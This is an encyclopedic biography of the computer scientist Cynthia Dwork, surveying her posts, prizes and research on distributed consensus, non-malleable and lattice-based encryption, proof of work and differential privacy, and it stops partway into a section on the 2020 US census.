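# Cynthia Dwork: Career, Research and Honors

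## Posts and honors, 1979 to 2026

Cynthia Dwork (born 1958) is an American theoretical computer scientist and the Gordon McKay Professor of Computer Science at Harvard University. With Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith, she invented differential privacy, a guarantee that the output of an analysis is almost equally likely whether or not any one person's data went into it. Earlier, she did foundational work in cryptography and on how computers can reach agreement when some of them fail. She now works mainly on fairness in automated decisions.

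Several of Dwork's results in theoretical computer science have found practical uses. The US Census Bureau used differential privacy to protect the answers to its 2020 count, and Dwork notes in *Cynthia Dwork*, a short intellectual biography, that every Apple device runs it. The Japan Prize Foundation traces the mechanism underlying cryptocurrencies to proof of work, a scheme Dwork published with the cryptographer Moni Naor in 1992 to deter spam. The scheme requires easily checked evidence that a computer has done a set amount of computation. Dwork did most of this work as a company employee and did not become a professor until she was 58.

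### Princeton, Cornell and MIT

The fullest record of Dwork's career is the CV on her Harvard site, which gives the month for most posts and has no entries after 2023. She earned a BSE in electrical engineering and computer science with honors from Princeton in 1979, and the department awarded her its Charles Ira Young medal for independent research. At Cornell she earned an MSc in 1981 and a PhD in 1983 under John Hopcroft, a leading figure in the theory of algorithms.

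Her thesis, *Bounds on Fundamental Problems in Parallel and Distributed Computation*, concerns how much time or communication basic tasks need when many processors work on them together. In two papers from those years on similar questions, she and Stephen Cook bounded the time that processors sharing one memory need to compute simple functions, and she and Dale Skeen studied how much work it takes for several computers to complete or abandon a transaction together without getting stuck when one of them fails.

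Sources differ slightly on Dwork's doctorate, but 1983 is the safer year for both the degree and the thesis. Her CV, the Mathematics Genealogy Project's entry *Cynthia Dwork* and Harvard Law School's *Cynthia Dwork* all give 1983 for the degree, and she was already at MIT that May. Indiana University's *Cynthia Dwork*, a profile for a cybersecurity program, also gives 1983 for the degree but dates the thesis to 1984. The entry in the Mathematics Genealogy Project, a database of doctorates, has the right thesis title and adviser but the wrong university, Alabama.

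She spent two years there, until May 1985, as a postdoctoral fellow in the Laboratory for Computer Science. Her host was Nancy Lynch, who works on the theory of distributed systems. In 1984 she, Lynch and Larry Stockmeyer presented a paper on reaching agreement under partial synchrony, a model of a network in which limits on message delay exist but are unknown, or hold only after some unknown time. The paper won a major prize in 2007.

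### Three company laboratories

Dwork joined the research staff of IBM's Almaden Research Center in California in August 1985 and stayed until June 2000, returning to MIT as a visiting scientist in 1989 and 1990. She then spent sixteen months at Compaq's Systems Research Center. In October 2001 she moved to Microsoft Research's new Silicon Valley campus. She was a principal researcher there when Knies reported the award in *Microsoft Research's Dwork Wins 2007 Dijkstra Prize*, and was a Distinguished Scientist by the time she resigned in 2023. She was also a consulting professor at Stanford from 1997 to 2006.

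The big American companies' research laboratories did science ahead of any particular product, and a theorist there could publish much as a professor would, without a teaching load. Dwork was working at IBM when she and her colleagues published non-malleable encryption in 1991, which prevents anyone from turning an encrypted message into the encryption of a related one. They published proof of work in 1992 and, in 1997, an encryption scheme based on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The first and third results seem unlikely to have been commissioned for a product.

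Dwork also worked on IBM's own problems. In 1995 she and thirteen co-authors published a paper on a digital library system at Almaden. Later she worked with three co-authors on merging the rankings of several search engines, and IBM named the result one of its three best papers of 2001 in computer science, electrical engineering and mathematics. By then she had left for Compaq. At Microsoft she returned to work on spam, and a 2004 patent filing lists her and eight other inventors for a system that makes senders of email solve computational puzzles.

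Knies mentions Leslie Lamport and Dahlia Malkhi, both prominent in distributed computing, as Dwork's colleagues at the Silicon Valley laboratory. McSherry also worked for Microsoft. The name "differential privacy" came from another colleague, Michael Schroeder, according to Lipton (2015) in *Cynthia Dwork and a Brilliant Idea*.

*Leading Silicon Valley computer scientist to join Harvard faculty* (2016), an announcement by Harvard's engineering school, credited Dwork with two dozen U.S. and foreign patents. Her CV lists twenty-four patents, all of them American, but half have the numbers of published applications. In one case, the list includes both an application and the patent that resulted from it. The patent office may have granted some of the other applications later under new numbers. "Two dozen filings" would be a more careful description.

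Researchers at company laboratories do not usually have doctoral students of their own. The genealogy database lists none for Dwork, though this is weak evidence because the same entry places her at the wrong university. She still mentored younger researchers, and *2020 Knuth Prize is awarded to Cynthia Dwork* (Frieze, Gabow, Nisan and colleagues, 2020) names ten of them, including Nissim and Smith, who are co-inventors of differential privacy.

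### Harvard, and the profiles that lag behind

Harvard announced the appointment in February 2016, and Dwork started in January 2017. She holds a chair in computer science and is affiliated with the law school and the statistics department. She also came as Radcliffe Alumnae Professor at Harvard's Radcliffe Institute for Advanced Study, where she was to spend two of her first five years as a fellow, free to pursue her own research. She was the fourth scientist among the fourteen professors Radcliffe had helped recruit to Harvard in this way.

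According to the dates in her CV, Dwork held posts at both Microsoft and Harvard for about six years, until 2023, and gave up the Radcliffe professorship in June 2022. Sources differ on her current posts. The Simons Foundation's *Cynthia Dwork, Ph.D* still lists both Radcliffe and Microsoft. Harvard Law School's profile for 2026–27 also lists Microsoft, as does the Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics' *Cynthia Dwork*, a page recent enough to include the Japan Prize. The National Academy of Sciences biography does not mention Harvard as an employer.

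The CV is the better guide here because Dwork wrote it and it gives an end date for each post, with the word "resignation" beside the Microsoft one. Institutions tend to reuse a biography from year to year. Harvard SEAS's *Cynthia Dwork*, the listing kept by the school where she has her chair, is consistent with the CV and mentions neither Radcliffe nor Microsoft. It lists her instead as founder of the Hire Aspirations Institute, which works on fairness in hiring platforms.

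### A journal, a conference and a lot of committees

Privacy in data analysis belonged to no single field when Dwork took it up. Frieze and colleagues point out that statisticians had worked on it since the 1960s and database researchers since the 1980s. In July 2005, the year before the differential privacy paper first appeared at a conference, she and the statistician Stephen Fienberg ran a workshop in Bertinoro, Italy, to get computer scientists and statisticians talking about privacy. It is one of thirty-one workshops and programs on her CV.

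She became a founding editor of the *Journal of Privacy and Confidentiality* in 2008 and has been its editor-in-chief since 2017. The journal version of the differential privacy paper appeared there in 2016, ten years after the conference version. She and Omer Reingold, a theorist and frequent co-author, founded the Symposium on Foundations of Responsible Computing, an annual conference for mathematical work on computing and society that first ran in 2020.

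She has also served on three panels of the US National Academies, which advise the government on scientific questions. The first, from 2006 to 2008, dealt with privacy in the use of data against terrorism. The second, from 2014 to 2016, dealt with the Defense Department's personnel data. The third started in 2015 and produced two reports in 2017 on how federal statistical agencies can combine data sources while protecting the privacy of the people in them.

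Dwork has held advisory posts at varied institutions. She was the first chair of the scientific advisory board at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, from 2016 to 2019. From 2017 to 2021 she advised AI Now, a New York institute critical of how companies and governments use AI. She joined the board of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaigning group in Washington, in about 2015; her CV has a question mark after the year.

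### Prizes and academies

| Year | Honor | Work recognized | Co-recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Edsger W. Dijkstra Prize in Distributed Computing | "Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony" (1984; journal 1988) | Nancy Lynch, Larry Stockmeyer |
| 2009 | PET Award for research in privacy-enhancing technologies | "An Ad Omnia Approach to Defining and Achieving Private Data Analysis" (2007 talk) | None |
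| 2016 | Theory of Cryptography Conference (TCC) Test of Time Award | "Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis" (2006) | Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim, Adam Smith |
| 2017 | Gödel Prize | The same 2006 paper | The same three |
| 2020 | Donald E. Knuth Prize | Body of work | None |
| 2020 | IEEE Richard W. Hamming Medal | Work in privacy, cryptography and distributed computing | None |
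| 2021 | ACM Paris Kanellakis Theory and Practice Award | Development of differential privacy | Avrim Blum, Irit Dinur, McSherry, Nissim, Smith |
| 2022 | RSA Conference Award for Excellence in Mathematics | Foundations of privacy and cryptography | Moni Naor |
| 2022 | 30-Year Test of Time Award, Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) | "Non-Malleable Cryptography" (1991) | Danny Dolev, Naor |
| 2023 | Test of Time Award, International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) | "Learning Fair Representations" (2013) | Richard Zemel, Yu Wu, Kevin Swersky, Toniann Pitassi |
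| 2025 | National Medal of Science | Body of work | None |
| 2026 | Japan Prize (electronics, information and communication) | Differential privacy, fairness and related work | None |

Six of the twelve honors reward a single paper: the Dijkstra and Gödel Prizes, the PET Award and the three test-of-time awards. Most of these can be given only some years after the paper is published. A Dijkstra paper must have had evident influence for at least a decade, and Penn State's *Smith wins Test of Time award for paper* gives the minimum wait for the TCC award as eight years. All the winning papers came out before Dwork joined Harvard, and all but the paper on consensus came out while she worked for IBM or Microsoft.

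The Knuth Prize is for contributions over a long period, as Salazar explains in *Cynthia Dwork wins Knuth Prize for Outstanding Contributions*. The Hamming Medal, the RSA award, the National Medal and the Japan Prize were also given for a body of work. The Kanellakis Award falls in between, since ACM, the main professional society for computing, gave it to six people for "separate but related work" on one idea.

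The 2007 prize committee called the principles in the consensus paper the pillars of "every fault tolerant system" built in the previous two decades, according to EATCS's *Edsger W. Dijkstra Prize in Distributed Computing*. The claim also appears in Dwork's National Academy of Sciences biography and in her own, which uses only the word "decades". The committee gave examples, including the Google file system, but "every" is a flourish of praise, and no one has surveyed all such systems to check it.

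The field is also small. That committee had six members, including Malkhi, from Dwork's laboratory, and Hagit Attiya, who had written a paper with all three winners. Reingold sat on the Gödel committee ten years later. The twelve prizes are therefore not independent opinions, though this matters little because other committees also chose Dwork's papers and career.

Dwork is a co-inventor of differential privacy, though her solo citations could easily suggest that she invented it alone. The Japan Prize Foundation, for instance, writes of "her 2006 proposal". EATCS's *2017 Gödel Prize* lists all four authors, and the Kanellakis Award added Blum and Dinur. The bloggers Richard Lipton and Ken Regan also credited Dwork alone in February 2015 and apologized the next day; *Still A Brilliant Idea* (Lipton 2015) credits all four. The Knuth committee credited Dwork with leading the growth of a whole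 scientific field over the decade after 2006, a claim that does not depend on who thought of the definition.

The National Medal of Science is Dwork's highest honor from the U.S. government. Arati Prabhakar, then the White House science adviser, presented it on January 3, 2025, according to the National Science & Technology Medals Foundation's *Cynthia Dwork*. The first sentence of the citation singles out public-key cryptography, and the second covers differential privacy. Dwork learned of the award the previous December while grading a final exam, according to Harvard SEAS's *Pioneer of modern data privacy Cynthia Dwork wins National Medal of Science*, which also notes that only a handful of computer scientists had received the medal, the last of them in 2007.

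That December message may be why Harvard SEAS later dated the medal 2024 in *Dwork awarded 2026 Japan Prize*. Sources also date the Kanellakis Award differently: ACM lists it as the 2021 award, while Dwork's CV gives 2022. Both dates are defensible, because the six winners received the 2021 award in May 2022, according to Smith's home page.

Dwork was elected to the National Academy of Engineering and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences in 2008, the National Academy of Sciences in 2014, and the American Philosophical Society in 2016. She is also a fellow of ACM. Her CV lists this honor under both 2015 and 2016, but the earlier year is correct. The publication database entry *Cynthia Dwork* has her in the class of 2015, for work on "database privacy, cryptography, and distributed computing".

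## Agreement between computers and cryptography, 1983 to 2004

### Agreement on an unreliable network

When Dwork arrived at MIT in 1983, a central problem in distributed computing was consensus, which means getting several computers to agree on one value even when some of them fail. A bank that keeps three copies of an account needs consensus whenever two withdrawals arrive at about the same time, because every copy must process them in the same order. In the standard form of the problem, each of N computers starts with its own value and exchanges messages with the others. All the working computers must settle on the same value, and if they all started with the same one, they must settle on that.

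How hard it is for computers to reach agreement, or consensus, depends on what they can assume about time. A synchronous network has known limits on how long a message takes and on how much faster one processor runs than another, so a computer that hears nothing by the deadline can conclude that the sender has failed. An asynchronous network has no such limits, and silence may only mean that a message is slow. At a conference in 1983, Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson presented a proof that no deterministic protocol (one that makes no random choices) can guarantee consensus in an asynchronous network if even one computer may crash. If a protocol never lets two computers decide differently, some order of message deliveries will keep the computers undecided forever. Dwork was able to respond to the result before the journal version came out in 1985.

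Dwork first asked how much synchrony computers need to reach consensus. In *On the Minimal Synchronism Needed for Distributed Consensus*, Dolev, Dwork and Stockmeyer varied five features of a system, such as whether messages arrive within a fixed time and whether they arrive in order. Of the 32 combinations, they identified four minimal ones that make consensus possible. But they treated each feature as either fully present or fully absent, which rarely matches real networks, where most messages arrive promptly but congestion occasionally occurs.

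Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (1988), proposed partial synchrony as a middle ground between synchronous and asynchronous systems. The designer of a protocol either does not know the limits on message delay and processor speed, or knows them but not the time T when they begin to hold. In the second case, the protocol must work no matter when T occurs.

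Their protocols rely on timing only to make progress, never to prevent disagreement. The computers take turns as coordinator. A coordinator proposes a value, the others lock it and acknowledge, and the coordinator decides on it once it has enough acknowledgments. The locks stop a later coordinator from deciding on a different value. Rounds may fail before T, which only delays the decision, and after T a round with a working coordinator eventually succeeds.

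A system needs more than 2t computers to survive t crashes, so it needs at least three to survive one. To survive t Byzantine faults, in which a computer may behave in any way, including sending contradictory messages, it needs more than 3t computers, or at least four for a single fault.

Suppose there are only two computers, A starting with 0 and B with 1, and either may crash. If A receives no messages from B, it must eventually decide alone, and it picks 0. Likewise, B picks 1 if it receives no messages from A. If both are working but the network is slow, they will disagree. With three computers, each decision can require the support of two. Any two pairs share at least one computer, and that computer will not support both values.

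This fails under a Byzantine fault, because the shared member may be the faulty one and tell one neighbor that it supports 0 and the other that it supports 1. With four computers, a decision can require three supporters. Any two groups of three share at least two members, at most one of which is faulty, so at least one honest computer belongs to both groups and prevents contradictory decisions. Digital signatures do not reduce the number of computers needed. In a synchronous network, they allow agreement despite any number of Byzantine faults, but here the faulty computer can sign two different statements, without forging anything, while a slow network keeps the recipients from comparing them.

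The National Science & Technology Medals Foundation repeats the prize committee's claim that every fault-tolerant system rests on this work. A weaker version of that claim has a lot of support. Miguel Castro and Barbara Liskov's practical Byzantine protocol of 1999 uses more than 3t computers and depends on timing only for progress. Jae Kwon presented his 2014 design for Tendermint, a blockchain system, as a modification of the 1988 protocol. HotStuff, a 2018 protocol that Malkhi helped to design, explicitly assumes partial synchrony.

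But "every" is wrong, because Tandem was selling fault-tolerant computers in the 1970s and many flight-control systems rely on tight, known timing. In 1983 Michael Ben-Or got around the impossibility result by letting computers toss coins, with no timing assumption at all, and some later systems use this approach. In the late 1980s Brian Oki and Liskov, and separately Leslie Lamport, also developed protocols that stay safe when timing fails, and much of industry's practice derives from theirs. The prize citation published by DISC, a conference on distributed computing, also credits the paper more modestly with giving practitioners "the right tool for building fault tolerant systems", which seems about right.

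### Sealed bids and non-malleable encryption

Dwork's cryptography research also dealt with participants who send messages they should not. In 1991 she introduced non-malleability with Danny Dolev and Moni Naor, then a colleague at IBM.

Their example was a town that invites construction companies to bid on building a new school. The town publishes a key that anyone can use to encrypt a bid, but only the town can read the encrypted bids. Company A encrypts a bid of $1,500,000 and sends it over an open line. Company B copies the encrypted bid and wants to submit a slightly lower one. It can do this without knowing A's bid if it can turn the encryption of that bid into the encryption of a slightly smaller number.

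In some schemes this is easy. Taher ElGamal's public-key scheme of 1985 hides a number by multiplying it by a secret mask. Company B can multiply the masked bid by the equivalent of nine-tenths in the scheme's modular arithmetic and submit the product. When the town removes the mask, it finds a bid of $1,350,000. Company B can also change the mask so that the two encrypted bids look unrelated.

Secrecy does not prevent this, because B learns nothing about A's bid. Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali had given the standard definition of secrecy in the early 1980s, which requires that an encrypted message not help anyone compute anything about its contents. Even the one-time pad, which hides a message perfectly, does not prevent the attack. If the cipher adds a random secret number to the bid, anyone who subtracts 100,000 from the encrypted bid on its way to the town lowers the real bid by 100,000.

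Dolev, Dwork and Naor therefore compared two rivals, one who sees A's encrypted bid and one who does not. A scheme is non-malleable if the rival who sees it has almost no better chance than the other of producing a bid related to A's in any chosen way. Company B may still guess that a school costs about $1.5 million and bid $1.4 million, since it could do that without seeing A's encrypted bid. The definition also leaves out exact copying, which no encryption can prevent. The town can deal with copies by requiring each company to put its name inside the encrypted message.

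They also built a scheme that met the definition. The sender encrypts the message several times under different public keys, attaches a zero-knowledge proof (one that reveals nothing except that the statement is true) that every copy contains the same message, and signs the package with a new signature key. The signature key determines which public keys the sender must use. A rival who changes anything needs a different signature key, and therefore at least one public key for which the original package contains no encryption to copy.

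The scheme was far too slow to use, but in 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher showed why such protection was needed. An attacker could recover a session secret from a web server that used the SSL protocol by sending it about a million altered versions of an encrypted message and watching which ones it rejected. The same year, Ronald Cramer and Victor Shoup published a practical scheme that resisted such attacks. Also in 1998, Mihir Bellare and colleagues proved that non-malleability and secrecy are equivalent against an attacker who can have other messages decrypted. Designers now usually state their goal as secrecy against that attacker, so most modern encryption includes the 1991 idea under another name.

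The paper extended non-malleability to other cryptographic tasks and, more broadly, examined what happens when protocols that are safe alone run side by side. Dwork continued this work with Naor and Amit Sahai, studying zero-knowledge proofs that many people run at once over the internet, where an attacker can interleave the conversations. Their solution used weak assumptions about how far the participants' clocks could drift apart, similar to the timing assumptions in her consensus work. The journal version came out in 2004, according to Dwork's CV.

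### A price for sending email

Dwork and Naor set out their 1992 scheme against spam in "Pricing via Processing". Email cost next to nothing to send, so a sender could profit even if almost everyone ignored the message. They suggested that mail programs discard a message from a stranger unless the sender had paid for it in computing time. (Markus Jakobsson and Ari Juels introduced the name "proof of work" in 1999.)

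The sender has to compute what the paper calls a pricing function. This function must be moderately hard to compute and very easy to check, and computing it for many messages at once must not reduce the work per message. The input includes the message, the recipient and the time, so a sender cannot reuse one answer for many addresses.

The simplest candidate in the paper is a square root modulo a large prime number. The recipient checks an answer by squaring it, which takes one multiplication. Finding the root takes the sender roughly one multiplication per binary digit of the prime, or about a thousand for a 1,000-bit prime. This gap is hard to widen without making the numbers unwieldy. Dwork and Naor's other candidates were weakened digital signatures that anyone could forge with some effort. These also had a secret shortcut, and an authority that knew it could compute the function easily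 and let approved bulk mailers through.

At 10 seconds of computing per message, one machine can send at most 8,640 messages a day, so sending a million a day would take 116 machines running nonstop. Someone who writes to 50 strangers a day would use a little over eight minutes of computing time, mostly in the background.

One weakness was that processors differ greatly in speed, so a computation that a spammer's new server could finish in a second might tie up an old laptop for much longer. The time needed to fetch data from main memory varies less between computers. In 2003 Martín Abadi and three colleagues published pricing functions limited by memory access, and Dwork, Andrew Goldberg and Naor published another with a proof of how many fetches it requires. To compute the latter, the sender follows a long, unpredictable path through a table of random numbers too big for the processor's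 fast cache. This work was part of Microsoft's Penny Black project, named after the British stamp of 1840 that moved the cost of postage from the recipient to the sender.

Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton argued against the whole approach in their 2004 paper "Proof-of-Work Proves Not to Work". They estimated how hard the puzzle would have to be to make spam unprofitable, and how hard it would have to be to hold back spammers who hijack other people's computers. The two estimates were close. They found from the records of a large internet provider that, at that difficulty, a significant number of honest senders could not have kept up their normal volume of mail.

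The objection about hijacked machines seems the most damaging. Someone who controls 10,000 of them can send 86.4 million messages a day at 10 seconds each and pays for none of the electricity. Memory-bound functions do not help, since the hijacked machines have their own memory.

The original proposal had a partial answer, because it exempted regular correspondents and gave legitimate bulk mailers the shortcut. Debin Liu and Jean Camp replied in 2006 that proof of work could succeed if the puzzle's difficulty depended on the sender's reputation, with easy puzzles for known good senders and hard ones for suspicious senders. That may well be true, but a mail system that can already distinguish good senders from bad ones has much less need of the puzzle. Microsoft built a version into Outlook 2007 but later dropped it, and mail systems relied on spam filters instead.

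In 1997 Adam Back proposed Hashcash, a proof-of-work system he had devised independently of Dwork and Naor. The sender tries numbers until a scrambling function, applied to the recipient's address and the number, gives a result that begins with, say, 20 zero bits. This takes about a million attempts on average, but the recipient can check the answer by running the function once. Hashcash is simpler than the 1992 functions and has no secret shortcut, so nobody has to trust an authority.

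The Bitcoin paper, published in 2008 under the name Satoshi Nakamoto, cites Back's Hashcash paper for its proof of work, but none of its eight references is to Dwork and Naor. Bitcoin also used the puzzle for a new purpose, deciding who may add the next block to a shared ledger. The consensus protocols of the 1980s count computers, which works only if everyone knows who is taking part. Bitcoin counts computational work instead, so an attacker gains nothing by inventing false identities. The link that the Japan Prize citation draws from Dwork to blockchain is therefore indirect. Dwork and Naor were the first to publish the general idea, but Back developed the mechanism and Nakamoto applied it to agreement.

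### Encryption from lattices

In 1997 Dwork and Miklós Ajtai, another IBM colleague, based a public-key encryption scheme on a problem about lattices, which are grids of points. The corners of the squares on graph paper form a two-dimensional lattice, and cryptographers use lattices with hundreds of dimensions. In that many dimensions, it is hard to find the shortest step from one grid point to another when the grid is described only by long, slanting steps. The scheme uses a version of this problem in which one shortest step is much shorter than any step in another direction.

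In their scheme, the private key describes a family of evenly spaced parallel sheets, and the public key is a large collection of points close to those sheets. To encrypt a 0, the sender adds a random selection of the public points, which gives another point close to a sheet. To encrypt a 1, the sender picks a point at random. Only the holder of the private key can check whether the point is near a sheet. Occasionally a random point falls near a sheet, and the recipient reads a 1 as a 0. Oded Goldreich, Goldwasser and Shai Halevi soon removed these errors. Such errors undermine the usual constructions of non-malleable encryption, so in 2004 Dwork, Naor and Omer Reingold found general ways to remove them from other schemes.

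The scheme became famous for its security proof. A problem can be hard in the worst case but easy in most cases. Some large numbers are very hard to factor, for example, but half of all numbers are even, so 2 is a factor. People generate keys at random, so a scheme can be insecure even if some of its keys are hard to break. In 1996, Ajtai had shown how to generate random lattice problems that are as hard as the worst case of certain other lattice problems. He and Dwork then proved a similar worst-case to average-case equivalence for public-key encryption. They showed that anyone who could break randomly chosen keys of their scheme could also solve every instance of the underlying lattice problem.

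The medals foundation calls the scheme the first lattice-based public-key system and the first with this equivalence. The second claim is safer because Goldreich, Goldwasser and Halevi circulated a lattice scheme at about the same time, and NTRU, a fast system that cryptographers also analyze with lattices, was presented in 1996.

In 1998 Phong Nguyen and Jacques Stern published an attack that recovered the scheme's private key, and their experiments suggested that a secure version would need impractically large keys. Even in 32 dimensions, the public key took up about 20 megabytes, and each bit of a message became thousands of bits when encrypted. The attack did not contradict the theorem, which applies as the number of dimensions grows but does not specify how many are enough.

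In 2005 Oded Regev made the approach much more efficient by basing encryption on "learning with errors", the problem of solving many linear equations that each contain a small random mistake. He linked this problem to worst-case lattice problems. Later researchers gave the equations a repeating algebraic structure, which shrank the keys further. In 2024 the US standards institute NIST adopted ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on secret keys that uses such structured lattices, and ML-DSA, for digital signatures. Both are meant to withstand quantum computers, which could break the older public-key systems. The smallest ML-KEM public key is 800 bytes. About 70% of the browser traffic reaching the internet company Cloudflare now uses ML-KEM, according to Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*.

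On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattices with results found by an internal version of its Claude model. One proves that a quantum computer can solve certain problems on lattices with this space-saving structure far faster than cryptographers had expected, once the structured pieces are large enough. Aaronson (2026) concluded in *Now It Can Be Told* that two of the main problems behind the new standards no longer count as hard for quantum computers.

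Aaronson soon added a necessary qualification to that conclusion, as Tsai (2026) records in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*. The attack scales well as the size n of each structured piece grows, but very badly as the number of pieces grows. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and get more security by adding pieces. A panel of cryptographers estimated in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that breaking even the smallest versions of the standards this way would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. The older attacks need far fewer operations but are already infeasible.

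*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) likewise finds no sign that the foundations are failing. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her reading of the attack agrees with the panel's. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) advises organizations that already use the standards to do nothing for now. The US government's call on December 2 for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography concerned other weaknesses, which AI companies had reported privately. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that those weaknesses do not affect the NIST standards.

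Nguyen and Stern broke the Ajtai-Dwork scheme at practical sizes but left its theory intact. The 2026 attack does not yet affect the new standards at practical sizes, but it weakens the theory behind them, and CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon. Ajtai and Dwork used lattices without the extra structure, and Anthropic found no better attack, quantum or conventional, on mainstream systems of that kind. The panel wants NIST to give priority to standards based on more varied designs, "even at some cost in efficiency".

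## Differential privacy and the dispute over the US census

### What exact totals give away

A statistical agency can publish nothing but totals and still reveal individual answers, because readers can combine the totals like equations in school algebra. Dwork and six colleagues (2026), in *An American privacy emergency*, illustrate this with a fictional county where two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each have one brewery and one bottling company. The North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottler are publicly owned. Suppose that the North Bend brewery has 12 employees and the bottler there 5, and that the South Bend brewery has 20 and its bottler 8. The agency never publishes a figure for a single firm, only these totals:

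| Total | Firms covered | Employees |
|---|---|---|
| A | Both North Bend firms | 17 |
| B | Both South Bend firms | 28 |
| C | Both breweries | 32 |
| D | Both bottlers | 13 |
| E | Both publicly owned firms | 20 |

C and E together count the North Bend brewery twice and each South Bend firm once. Subtracting B removes the South Bend firms and leaves 24, so the North Bend brewery has (C + E − B)/2 = 12 employees. The other three figures follow by subtraction, without using D.

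The example slightly understates the protection that coarsening (rounding, grouping or publishing ranges) can give, because the agency only groups firms and then publishes exact totals. Rounding all five totals to the nearest ten would prevent an exact solution. A reader could still work out that the North Bend brewery has between 8 and 16 employees, and more tables could narrow that range.

In 2003, Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim considered a database that holds one secret bit, 0 or 1, for each of n people, and an attacker who asks how many people in various random groups have a 1. They proved that if the errors in the answers are much smaller than the square root of n, an attacker who asks enough questions can recover nearly every bit. For a million people, the errors would have to be very roughly a thousand or more to prevent this.

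The US Census Bureau attacked its own tables from the 2010 census and reconstructed the location, sex, age and ethnicity of 46 percent of the population, according to The Markup. It then re-identified more than 52 million people by linking the records to commercial databases. The demographers Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper objected that guesswork would produce many of the same matches. John Abowd, the bureau's former chief scientist, and his colleagues replied in 2023 that an attacker could confirm from the published tables alone that the reconstruction was perfect in 70 percent of census blocks, home to 97 million people. Guesswork cannot explain matches that the attacker can verify, though a reconstructed record still has no name attached.

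### The 2006 definition

Dwork, Frank McSherry, Nissim and Adam Smith proposed a way to limit such leaks in "Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis", the paper that later won the Gödel Prize. They measured privacy by how much one person's data can affect what an analysis produces. Let D and D′ be two databases that differ only in one person's data, and let M be an analysis that includes some randomness. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

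Pr(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(M(D′) ∈ S).

One person's data cannot make any result much more or less likely. With ε = 0.5, the factor e^ε is about 1.65, so an attacker who starts out 50% sure that someone is in the data can end up at most 62% sure, whatever else the attacker knows.

The authors' names are in alphabetical order, as is usual in theoretical computer science, and the paper does not list individual contributions. Their earlier work partly shows how they arrived at it. Nissim had developed the 2003 attack with Dinur. In 2004, Dwork and Nissim showed that modest noise is enough if the number of questions is limited, and in 2005 they worked with McSherry and Avrim Blum to extend the approach to machine learning. Smith joined Dwork, McSherry and Nissim for the 2006 paper.

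The paper also showed how to meet this definition by adding random noise to the answer to a query. The amount of noise depends on the query's sensitivity, which is the most that one person's data can change the answer. The noise comes from a Laplace distribution, a peaked curve centered on zero, with scale sensitivity/ε. Adding it to the true answer centers the curve on that answer, and the curve falls by a factor of e for each scale-length away from its center. One person's data can shift the center by at most ε scale-lengths, so the probability of any given answer changes by at most a factor of e^ε, as the definition requires.

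A count of people has sensitivity 1, so at ε = 0.5 the scale of the noise is 2. The typical error (the standard deviation) is about 3, and 95% of the time the published count is within 6 of the truth. The noise doesn't depend on the size of the true count, so an error of 3 is 10% of a count of 30 but 0.01% of a count of 30,000. Differential privacy therefore works better for large populations, which frustrates people who study small ones.

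Privacy losses also add up. Two analyses of the same data at ε = 0.5 have a combined ε of at most 1, so an agency can set a total privacy budget and divide it among its tables. Coarsening provides no comparable way to track the total privacy loss.

Hiding a whole firm takes far more noise than hiding one employee. If a brewery could have up to 20 employees, the sensitivity is 20 and the noise scale at ε = 0.5 rises to 40. The typical error is then about 57, more than the 45 people who work at all four firms in the example. Dwork and the co-signers are right that noise prevents exact reconstruction, but no method can both fully hide the North Bend brewery and publish a useful figure for a county with two breweries. The Census Bureau's older method for business statistics, which changed each firm's figures by a random percentage, distorted the figures less but didn't guarantee that a firm would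 be fully hidden.

### Inference about people and reuse of data

Differential privacy does not prevent every inference about a person. If a study shows that smoking causes cancer, an insurer may raise the premiums of every smoker, including those who took no part in the study. Dwork proved in 2006, partly with Moni Naor, that no useful statistics can rule out such inferences. For example, an attacker who knows that a woman is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman can work out her height from a table of average heights, even if the averages do not include her data.

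This became a dispute in 2021, when political scientists at Harvard and elsewhere found that they could still predict people's race from their names and the Census Bureau's protected data. Dwork and several colleagues replied in "Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation" that such predictions work about equally well whether or not the person answered the census. The harm comes from a pattern in the population, and preventing it would mean publishing no useful statistics about race. The reply is a sound defense of differential privacy's definition of privacy, but it does little to reassure someone who mainly objects to being classified.

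The same property helps scientists avoid false findings. Analysts often set aside "holdout" data to check a finding, but if they keep adjusting the analysis after each check, they begin to fit the quirks of the holdout too. In 2015, Dwork, Vitaly Feldman, Moritz Hardt, Toniann Pitassi, Omer Reingold and Aaron Roth published a remedy, the reusable holdout, in *Science*. Their algorithm compares a result on the main data with the same result on the holdout. If the two are close, it returns only the main result. Otherwise, it returns the holdout result with some noise. In one test they used random data, on which no classifier can truly beat 50% accuracy. Ordinary reuse of the holdout produced an apparent accuracy of about 63%, whereas the new method correctly reported about 50%. Dwork and Roth had already written the field's standard textbook, *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*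 (2014).

### Companies and the 2020 census

Google began using differential privacy in its Chrome browser in 2014, and Apple followed on its phones and computers in 2016. Both used a version in which each device adds noise before sending anything, so users do not have to trust the company with their raw data. This version adds much more noise in total, which only a company with millions of users can average away.

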